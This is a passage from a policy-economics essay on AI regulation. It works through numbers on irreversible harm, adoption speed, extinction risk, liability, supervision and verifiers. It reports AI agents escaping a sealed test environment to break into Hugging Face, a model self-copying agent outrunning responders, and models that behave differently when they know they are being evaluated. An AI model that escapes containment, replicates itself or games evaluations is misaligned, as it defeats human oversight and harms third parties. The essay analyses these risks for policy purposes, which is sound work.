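The rule also has to be able to prevent some of the additional harm. Suppose American developers' models cause $100 million of harm a year, and an American rule prevents 20% of it. Total harm later triples, but all of the increase comes from foreign open-weight models that the rule doesn't cover. The rule still prevents $20 million, so e falls to about 7% of the new total. The growth in harm may justify some other rule, but it isn't a reason to tighten this one.

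### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

So far, a dollar of harm has counted the same whether or not anyone can undo it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why irreversible harm deserves extra caution. They considered decisions such as building on wilderness, which nobody can restore afterwards. Building now therefore gives up the chance to use what people learn later, while waiting still leaves the option to build.

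Suppose releasing an AI system yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will cause harm of 200.

| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm, and waiting reveals whether the system is dangerous | 20 − 0.1 × 200 = **0** | 0.9 × 10 = **9** |
| The developer can withdraw a dangerous system after one period, with harm of only 20 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = **17** | **9** |
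| Nobody can undo the harm, and waiting reveals nothing | **0** | **0**, by never releasing it |

Waiting is better only in the first situation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the same conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Economists call the gain from being able to learn before deciding the quasi-option value, and here it is 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare it to a tax that decision-makers should add to the irreversible choice if they have ignored the chance to learn.

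They also stress that an irreversible action can still be right. If the chance of danger in the first situation were 4%, releasing now would be worth 12 and waiting 9.6. Waiting is better only when the chance is above about 5.3%.

The review during the wait must also be good enough. Suppose it recognises a dangerous system with probability p, and the government allows the release of whatever passes. There is a 90% chance of gaining 10, and a 10% × (1 − p) chance of losing 190, so waiting is worth

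**9 − 19 × (1 − p)**

This is positive only if p is above about 53%, so a review that finds 40% of dangerous systems isn't enough to justify releasing the ones that pass.

When harm is irreversible, evidence that tests don't work can support a stricter rule rather than release without a review. For example, if the chance of danger is 15% instead of 10%, releasing now loses 10 on average, and a ban is better than either releasing or doing a weak review.

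### Why a better technology might spread more slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries that adopted it won't be able to switch back. A disaster does more damage the more productive the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add others as confidence grows.

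In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The disaster would cost each affected industry between one and five times its output, and half of the industries that had adopted the technology couldn't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

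A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Faster improvement increases the potential damage along with the benefits. It also puts more of those benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of the total.

The previous step reached the opposite conclusion, that delay sacrifices more benefits as a system improves. Which conclusion holds depends mainly on how much damage the system could do. Acemoglu and Lensman find that where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the value the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. A law could therefore let AI spread quickly in translation and slowly in the control of power stations.

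Learning is also very slow in their example. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If disasters tended to appear ten times as fast, the same fall would take two years. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the right values for AI, so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrative.

Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this by taxing each industry's use of the technology at a rate equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single tax rate for every industry often wouldn't solve the problem, because the most dangerous industry may be one where firms have little to lose. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely enough. Acemoglu and Lensman see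 a similar logic in the EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses.

### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms can be discovered only through use. For example, generative AI could discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or help them by giving each student a personal tutor. A laboratory test can't show which effect will be larger once whole schools have adapted.

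Suppose a system yields 10 per period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 40 of damage per period. If people cannot learn more about it, nobody should adopt it, because it loses 2 per period on average. Now suppose one period of use reveals whether the system is harmful, and people can then stop using it. Adoption loses 2 on average in the first period and gains 7 on average in the second, for a total of 5. A cautious government should then allow the system because it is uncertain about the harm.

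The table gives Gans's results for how the prospect of learning should change the speed of adoption.

| How people learn about the harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the benefits looked larger than the harm to begin with; otherwise, perhaps adopt faster |
| Through research | No change | Adopt more slowly if the benefits looked larger than the harm to begin with; otherwise, no change |

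Economists had a similar dispute about developing wilderness in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but they thought scientists could usually study environmental damage without any development. With AI, too, some harms are easier to study in advance than others. Researchers can test whether a model helps an untrained person make a pathogen, and nobody should want to find that out from experience. Effects on jobs or schools are much harder to test beforehand. Evaluation awareness strengthens Gans's case because it makes laboratory tests less informative.

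A limited trial can sometimes provide the information at low risk. The system discussed earlier has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm of 200. If a trial with 5% of users would reveal whether it is dangerous, and a dangerous system would do only 5% of the harm during the trial, the trial would be worth 0.5 + 9 − 1 = 8.5, almost as much as knowing the answer in advance. But if the harm spreads beyond the trial, as a pathogen would, a dangerous system does the full 200 and the trial's expected value is −10.5. Releasing a model's weights to a small group of testers has the same problem if any of them can pass on a copy.

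A pause without research doesn't help. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. A bill that would pause AI development for six months should therefore specify which experiments researchers will run in that time and which results would end or extend the pause. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible, which would reduce the need for caution.

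### Trading growth against the risk of extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile if

**δ × v < g**

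Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. For Americans it is about 6, since economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. Suppose g is 10%. If δ is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than g, so it is worth having. If δ is 2%, it costs 12%, which is more than g, so people should stop at once.

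As people become richer, v rises, so even at a δ of 1% they should eventually stop. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

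Caution can also lead to deaths. In a second version of the model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt the technology. Under the assumption that extra income loses its value faster, Jones finds that they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for growth of 10% a year. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%. Without longer lives, they should accept only up to 7.1%, even for unlimited wealth. So if H includes the people AI might kill, K has to include the people it might save.

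Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they would accept less risk.

Governments have other options besides stopping AI or accepting the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what it would be worth spending to make AI safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. Roughly,

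**share of GDP ≈ effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and the average person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8% of GDP.

Effectiveness matters here much as e does in the test e × H > K, because even the risk of extinction doesn't justify a measure that has no effect. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the right amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. But in about a third of them the right amount was zero, according to Gilson (2026), because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't have reduced it.

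### Why an early response can work when a late one cannot

A rule's timing affects both e and H. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly connect to one another and to infrastructure, so a fault in one can spread to many. For example, if a widely used stock-trading program has a dangerous flaw, a regulator may have to act before the losses are visible.

Suppose an AI agent copies itself from computer to computer. It starts with 100 copies and the number doubles every day, while responders can remove 10,000 copies a day. If responders start on day 6, when there are 6,400 copies, they can remove them all within two days. By day 7 there are 12,800, and they multiply faster than responders can remove them. Officials would know more about the agent on day 7, but by then the same response would fail.

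Acting early also means acting on false alarms. If stopping the agent costs $5 million and an outbreak would cost $500 million, officials should respond to every alarm as long as more than one in 100 is real. If a response costs $100 million, perhaps because it shuts down a large cloud provider, more than one alarm in five has to be real. A regulator that expects to act on weak evidence should therefore prepare cheap, temporary measures.

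### Rules that tighten when capabilities surge

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way to adjust rules to the pace of progress. Since the 2008 crisis, bank regulators have been able to require more capital during credit booms and less in calmer periods. Mehta would do the same for the AI systems that developers run inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and less regulated. A system's potential for damage would be

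**computing power used in training × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. A system with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 counts for 40% of its computing power. If its developer then connects it to many more computers and its reach rises to 1, it counts for 80%.

A public index would track how fast the total was rising across the largest developers. During a surge, the regulator would have to decide whether to require measures such as stronger isolation or more independent audits, and explain its decision publicly. Requirements would relax when progress slowed. Mehta thinks rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

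This makes some sense, because during a surge H is rising and the tests are probably least suited to the new models. But a surge also produces the most useful new systems, so delay withholds more benefit. The index would also be only as good as its scores. A system in a sealed test environment has a reach close to zero, and OpenAI's agents were in such an environment before they broke into Hugging Face. Mehta deals with this by giving every highly capable model a minimum score for reach.

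Mehta also acknowledges that developers who expect tighter rules may rush to release a model before the rules arrive, or conceal their progress, and that the scores could give officials false confidence because they are estimates built on other estimates. Nobody can step in after a dangerous AI system has spread the way a central bank can lend to failing banks when capital rules turn out to be too weak.

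### Limits that developers propose for themselves

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every developer accepts. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls as prediction improves. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and raising that chance to one in four lowers its perplexity to 4.

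But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and a limit on perplexity would probably push them to use more of it. This training can make a model better at breaking into computers, say, without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its models more dangerous without breaking the agreement. A limit based on tests of dangerous skills would be harder to get round, but it would be more complicated and suffer from evaluation awareness, where models recognize that they are being tested and act differently.

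Altman and Brockman want an agreement because a developer that slows down alone may achieve very little. Gilson reports that Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that its rivals will carry on whatever it does. If a developer pauses and its customers move to a rival with equally dangerous models, the developer loses business but the harm continues, so e is close to zero.

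Anthropic used to promise that it would pause under certain conditions. Mehta notes that a new version of its safety policy, in force since February 2026, replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is probably when the promise matters most. If a limit is worth having, that is a good reason to make it binding on all developers.

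A national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals, so some politicians conclude that their country should drop its safeguards to stay ahead. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the lead wouldn't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a strong objection to giving up safety in the hope of a permanent advantage. But the same evidence weakens the case for limits that other countries don't share. If rivals catch up that quickly, a strict limit at home delays a dangerous capability by only a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

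### When nobody knows how large the harm is

Jones chose yearly risks of 1% and 2% only as illustrations, yet going from 1% to 2% changed the answer from 40 more years of AI to none. Better figures are not available. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, but these estimates are opinions about something that has never happened.

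A very large H can also make the test useless. A 1% chance over ten years of an event that kills all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion, or $3.4 trillion a year. A rule that prevented one part in 100,000 of this would be worth $34 million a year. But nobody could distinguish such a rule from one that did nothing, or from one that slightly increased the danger by driving research into secrecy. When a supporter's case depends on an enormous H and a tiny e, we should ask for evidence that e is above zero.

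Uncertainty about H matters less in a choice between two rules that address the same harm. Suppose compulsory audits would prevent 10% of the harm for $50 million a year, and a licensing system would prevent 15% for $300 million. The audits are worth having if H is above $500 million. Replacing them with licensing would prevent another 5% for an extra $250 million, which is worthwhile only if H is above $5 billion. People who can't agree on a figure for H may still agree that it lies between $500 million and $5 billion, and then they should choose the audits.

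### Power that is hard to take back

Strong controls also create dangers. Mehta warns that a body with enough power over developers to prevent a catastrophe could use it to spy on their research, demand secret access to their systems, or punish companies that are out of political favour. High compliance costs can also drive out smaller developers and leave the technology with a few companies. This is what Hirschman calls the jeopardy thesis, the argument that a reform may work but endanger an earlier achievement. It applies especially to emergency powers, which some American bills would create.

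The expected damage from abuse belongs in K, and the argument about irreversibility applies to it too. Suppose a law would prevent harm of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that a government will abuse it and do lasting damage of 200. Adopting the law permanently is then worth 0, like releasing the AI system in the earlier example. If the law instead expires after one period unless the legislature renews it, and this limits the damage from abuse to 20, adopting it is worth 17.

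Mehta recommends such expiry dates, but they give little protection if the government that has abused the power also controls the vote to renew it. Mehta would therefore add court review, penalties for using developers' data for other purposes, and an oversight board that includes both developers and civil society.

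## Seventh step: consider other instruments before choosing more or less

Suppose a harm costs $500 million a year. A licensing rule that prevented 5% of it would save $25 million but cost $40 million, so it would fail the test. A duty to report incidents might prevent 4%, or $20 million, for $5 million. The critics of licensing would then be right to oppose it, but they should not conclude that the government should do nothing.

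Some critics accept this. An opinion article from the Office of Representative Liccardo argues that traditional regulation can't contain AI's risks because developers can't predict everything their models will do, and it calls for a "referee" instead of a regulator. To compare such alternatives, we need to know whether each one deters more harm, raises the detection rate (p) or the correction rate (c), or lowers the cost (K).

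### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Victims usually notice the harm and have a reason to collect evidence, so liability can deter carelessness even when the regulator's p is close to zero. It does little for c, because courts mostly act after the damage is done. K is mostly legal costs, which arise only when something goes wrong.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He gave four criteria for choosing between them:

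1. **Who knows more about the risk?** If companies know more than officials, liability lets them choose their own precautions. AI developers do know more, though they also miss a lot.
2. **Can the company pay for the harm?** If not, it has too little reason to prevent it. Most AI accidents would be affordable for a large developer, but a catastrophe would not.
3. **Would anyone sue successfully?** Companies can escape if the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose.
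4. **What does each system cost to run?** Regulators have to check careful companies as well as careless ones, while courts deal only with cases of harm. This matters less for frontier AI, because there are so few developers to check.

The first and last criteria usually favour liability and the other two favour regulation. Shavell concluded that most risks call for some of each.

The second criterion is the most important for catastrophic risks. A developer that cares only about its average profit takes a precaution if

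**q × r × (L or A, whichever is smaller) > cost of the precaution**

Here q is the chance that victims sue and win, r is how much the precaution reduces the chance of an accident, L is the harm, and A is the most the developer can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 2%. It saves the developer up to $300 million a year in expected damages, so the developer will take it if q is above two-thirds.

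Now suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would reduce its yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would prevent $1 billion of harm a year on average. But a developer that can pay only $50 billion would save at most $50 million a year in damages on average, so it would skip the precaution even if victims were certain to win their lawsuits. A legislature can make developers buy insurance, which raises A and gives insurers a reason to inspect them, but no insurer could pay $1 trillion either.

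### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. The suit relies on California's laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. These laws apply to any business, so they may cover conduct during testing that SB 53's definition of a serious incident mostly misses. But developers can't tell in advance exactly what such general laws require.

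The state learned during its investigation that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The state alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state stronger means of obtaining documents, so the state could find faults that the investigation didn't reveal.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The deterrent effect of the fines therefore depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

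The state also wants the court to prohibit the unfair practices and restore money people lost. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could do more for safety than the fines, because it could prevent the next break-in. But California filed its suit four months after the attack, and a contested case can last for years, during which developers release several generations of models.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It also pointed to its published technical report and the independent investigation it had commissioned. If the problem is that widespread, a judgment against OpenAI would help mainly by deterring its competitors. It could also discourage them from disclosing their own incidents, since the state is now using OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents against it. A lower penalty for companies that report their own violations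 would reduce this risk.

The case will not test all of Shavell's argument, because the state, as plaintiff, is mostly asking for penalties and orders rather than compensation for victims. Hugging Face, for example, would have to bring its own claim for damages.

### Supervisors who stay in contact with the company

Bank supervisors can read internal documents, question staff at any level, and ask for changes before anyone has broken a rule. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Wills would bar AI developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a given size, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting reports and spreading good practice among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release or, in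 an extreme case, revoke a licence.

This could raise both p and c. A supervisor who could see OpenAI's internal alerts might have asked its staff to justify continuing the tests after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the break-in. But the supervisor would still have had to understand what the alert meant, and OpenAI's own managers did not.

Supervision needs many staff per company, but there are few frontier developers. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Teams of 20 at five AI developers would total 100 people. At $400,000 per person, they would cost $40 million a year, which is worth paying if H is $1 billion and the teams prevent more than 4% of it. Any delays they caused would add to K.

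Even well-staffed supervisors sometimes fail. Silicon Valley Bank and two other large American banks collapsed in the spring of 2023, although they had mostly complied with the rules. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that the supervisors' shortcomings had lasted for years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties, and expects such failures to recur even when an agency's leaders want strong supervision. Outsiders cannot easily judge a supervisory team's work, so agencies try to control their staff through standard procedures. These procedures discourage staff from using their own judgement, which is the main reason for having supervisors, and can burden banks with pointless demands.

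Tarullo thinks bank supervisors should preserve the balance between lending and risk already built into the rules on capital and liquidity. No such balance exists for AI, so two supervisors could agree on the facts about a model but disagree about whether its risk was acceptable, with no rule to settle the disagreement.

Banking also shows why supervisors need moderate penalties. Under the law of 1863, federal examiners could close a bank that broke the rules, but this was often too drastic, so they tolerated some violations. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. If an AI supervisor could only ban a model, it would probably let many smaller faults pass, and c would be low.

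Koonin's objection that developers could move abroad or publish their models also applies to supervision. Banks can't avoid supervision this way because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank.

The more supervision costs a developer, the more likely it is to move to another country. Suppose moving would cost $3 billion in new data centres, lost staff and lost customers. If supervision costs $100 million a year, the developer would need 30 years to recover the $3 billion, so it will stay. If supervision holds back products worth $2 billion a year, it would need only 18 months. A government can make leaving less attractive by supervising every developer that sells to its citizens, wherever the developer is based. But it would still have trouble inspecting tests in another country, and it has no power over foreign developers that don't need its market.

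Supervisors may also become too friendly with the companies they watch, especially if they hope to work there later for more money. Agencies can rotate staff every few years, make them wait before joining the industry, and have separate teams examine the same issue at every developer. Wills adds that supervisors' access makes them a target for hackers, who could steal several developers' secrets from one office.

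### Licensed private verifiers

A government that can't hire enough experts could license private ones and require developers to use them. Proponents call this a regulatory market. The government sets safety targets, and private verifiers compete to check whether developers meet them. Competition should encourage verifiers to invent better tests, which would raise p.

How the government pays verifiers matters a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found in an early model of markets for verifiers that the obvious method, a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, discourages good work. Developers in the model can see how thorough their verifier is, and they behave safely if a thorough one would probably catch them. A thorough verifier then catches nobody and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying verifiers every time, except when the government finds that they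 missed unsafe conduct.

In a simplified example, a thorough inspection costs the verifier $1 million and makes the developer behave safely. A careless inspection costs nothing, and the developer behaves unsafely. The payment is $3 million, and m is the chance that the government discovers what a careless verifier missed.

| How the government pays | Thorough verifier earns | Careless verifier earns |
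|---|---|---|
| Only for catching an unsafe developer | 0 − 1 = **−$1 million** | **$0** |
| Always, unless it discovers a miss | 3 − 1 = **$2 million** | **$3 million × (1 − m)** |

Under the second method, being thorough pays better if m is above one-third. More generally, m has to exceed the cost of a thorough inspection divided by the payment. A government that discovered only 6% of misses, roughly New York City's detection rate for hiring tools, would have to pay about 17 times what a thorough inspection costs. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can lead verifiers to slow down developers whose systems carry little risk. With a regulatory market, the government has fewer inspections to do but still needs to be good at checking.

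Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes a related criticism of more recent American proposals. He concludes that they reorganise state oversight instead of replacing it, because someone has to license the verifiers, give them access to developers' systems, let them demand information, and back them when they withdraw a certificate. He also compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies, because both take payment from the companies they judge. Gujarat reduced this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund.

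A market of private assessors may also be unnecessary. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry that doesn't exist yet.

One proposal for private oversight is a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal by July 2026. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it enforces laws passed by Congress as well as industry standards. Yet the campaign group Better Markets found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with this government backing. AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model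 Forum, but Lawfare notes that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

Stout would focus on access to the most dangerous capabilities. For example, providers could check the identity of customers who want them and watch for suspicious use. Most users would notice nothing, so K could be low. But such checks would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from the developer's own test, and they don't work for open-weight models.

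### Rules on companies instead of models

Supervisors and verifiers both need to know whom to examine. Many proposals cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such thresholds soon go out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, released at about the time of the veto, was better at programming and mathematics than many frontier models, but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of its kind improve their answers by using more computing power on each one, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power.

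Even the computing power used in training is hard to count. Officials would have to decide whether to include what a developer uses to generate training data or wastes on a failed run. If one of the developer's models discovers a more efficient design, they would also have to decide whether a small model with that design counts as a large one. Developers could exploit those decisions to stay just below the threshold.

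Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. A regulator could check this from a company's accounts, without deciding which of its models count. That lowers K, both for the regulator and for small developers who would otherwise have to prove they are exempt. It can also raise p, because the duties can extend to everything a company does before release, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) has asked how the government can work with industry to prepare for risks from undisclosed AI agents that developers use internally.

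For a laboratory that spends billions on research before it has anything to sell, spending is also a better measure than revenue, which California and New York use.

Any such threshold can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, and this becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. If 100 companies could build dangerous models instead of five, the supervisory teams in the earlier example would cost $800 million a year instead of $40 million. The government would then have to supervise each company less closely, or rely more on resilience.

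### Building capacity before adding restrictions

Another option is to prepare to regulate. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments avoid heavy restrictions for now, while they hire experts, collect information and acquire legal powers they can use quickly if needed. The paper argues that an agency takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will be too late.

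This argument is compatible with some current rules. Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting duties, whistleblower protections, legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute, and the capacity to test models before release, including through mandatory tests. They expect these measures to cost developers very little and taxpayers rather more.

We can estimate the value of preparing. Suppose a capable agency takes three years to build at $84 million a year, and a danger may then appear that would do $20 billion of harm. A prepared government could prevent 30% of the harm and an unprepared one 5%, so being prepared would save $5 billion if the danger appeared. The agency costs $252 million, which is worth paying if the chance of the danger is above about 5%. Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that the stakes are so large that almost anything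 that slightly improves the outcome is justified. This argument has the problem described in the previous step, which is that a very large H can justify any measure, including one that does nothing.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more selective. They are unsure whether governments should ever slow AI research down, so they look for measures that would be worth having either way. A measure has to meet five conditions:

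- It targets only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It is cheap, or clearly useful, even if the feared risks never appear.
- It doesn't put cautious developers or countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

They recommend letting the American testing centre place staff inside AI companies. They also recommend funding tools for verifying how countries use their AI chips, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide by some estimates.

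Capacity can also determine whether an existing rule has any effect. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which the centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers can release them anyway if it misses a deadline. If the centre finished only 30% of its evaluations on time, developers could release the other 70% of models without a completed evaluation.

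Preparing fails if the danger arrives before the agency is ready, or if the agency has experts but no power to act. A later government can also undo the work. Tarullo cites an October 2025 report that the Federal Reserve would cut its bank supervision staff by 30%.

### AI tools for regulators

Agencies could also use AI themselves. Tarullo thinks this may be the best hope of repairing bank supervision, and that it may become essential as banks use more AI to manage their risks. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) says supervisors traditionally set their priorities once a year, by committee, and carry most of them over from the year before. S&P Global finds that financial supervisors are adopting AI more slowly than the firms they oversee, partly because they lack data, skilled staff and computing systems.

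For an AI regulator, the most immediate use of AI would be reading records. If a developer has a million transcripts of its agents' work and 100 of them show a serious fault, a tool that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts would flag about 10,090. An official who can read 100 a day would need 101 days to read the flagged transcripts and would find 90 of the faults. Without the tool, the official could read only 1% of all the transcripts in that time and would find about one fault.

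The tool could fail in ways that staff don't notice. METR had to rely on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to analyse that attack. A regulator should at least use a model from a different developer and plant some known faults to see whether the tool finds them.

### Whether better tools make better agencies

The legal scholar Nick Caputo and the economist James Broughel debated this in August 2026. Caputo sees bureaucracy as a system through which society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers. AI could improve each function and make agencies' reasoning easier for outsiders to follow. He therefore expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps to grow with it.

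Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that agencies' main problem is often their incentives rather than a lack of information. The reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones behind its decision. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI will help them write more convincing justifications for what they already wanted to do.

Broughel also expects AI to worsen some of the information agencies receive. American agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider the important ones. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably something useful to say. Once AI can write such comments for almost nothing, officials can't tell which ones come from people who know the subject. They may start to ignore all comments, and well-informed people will then stop writing them. Fake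 comments were already a problem in 2017, when the American telecoms regulator repealed its net neutrality rules and nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fabricated.

In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions.

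They disagree partly about whether p or c limits an agency. If new tools raise p from 20% to 60% but officials still get only 10% of the faults they find corrected, the share of harm that the agency prevents rises from 2% to 6%, leaving deterrence aside. If c also rose to 50%, the share would be 30%. In the Hugging Face and Volkswagen cases, people noticed problems long before anyone corrected them, which supports Broughel. Caputo's answer works only if outsiders can see what an agency knew and when, not just the reasons it published. A legislature that pays for AI tools could therefore also require the agency to publish how many serious faults it found and how long each took to correct.

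### Which instrument suits which weakness

The table lists common weaknesses of regulators, the instruments that can still work despite each one, and what those instruments need.

| Weakness | Instruments that tolerate it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator rarely finds faults before they cause harm | Liability | Harm that victims can trace and the developer can pay for |
| The regulator can't see inside the company | Supervision, whistleblower protection | A legal right to information, and staff who understand it |
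| The regulator finds faults but can't get them corrected in time | Supervision with moderate penalties | Power to act before the harm, and willingness to use it |
| The regulator has too few experts | Licensed verifiers, AI tools | A public body that can catch careless verifiers and test the tools |
| Definitions go out of date | Company-based rules, supervision, liability under general laws | Few enough dangerous developers to watch, or courts that can judge new technology |
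| Officials have little reason to act | Liability, because victims can sue without them | Independent courts |
| Nobody yet knows how large the harm is | Capacity-building, reporting duties | Enough time before the danger arrives, and stable funding |
| Developers can leave, or strangers already have the model | Resilience | Hospitals, utilities and other likely victims that can put defences in place |

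## Three current decisions worked through

Governments are now deciding whether to make safety testing compulsory in the United States, how long to delay the EU's duties for high-risk AI, and whether to restrict open-weight models. Nobody knows H, the expected harm, well enough to apply the test e × H > K directly to these decisions, but we can rearrange it to find the break-even value, the smallest H at which a rule is worth its cost. A rule that costs $2 billion a year and prevents 5% of the harm breaks even when H is $40 billion. If it prevents only 2.5%, H has to be $80 billion.

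### Should American testing before release stay voluntary or become binding?

Under voluntary agreements, American developers already let the federal testing centre, CAISI, check some of their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

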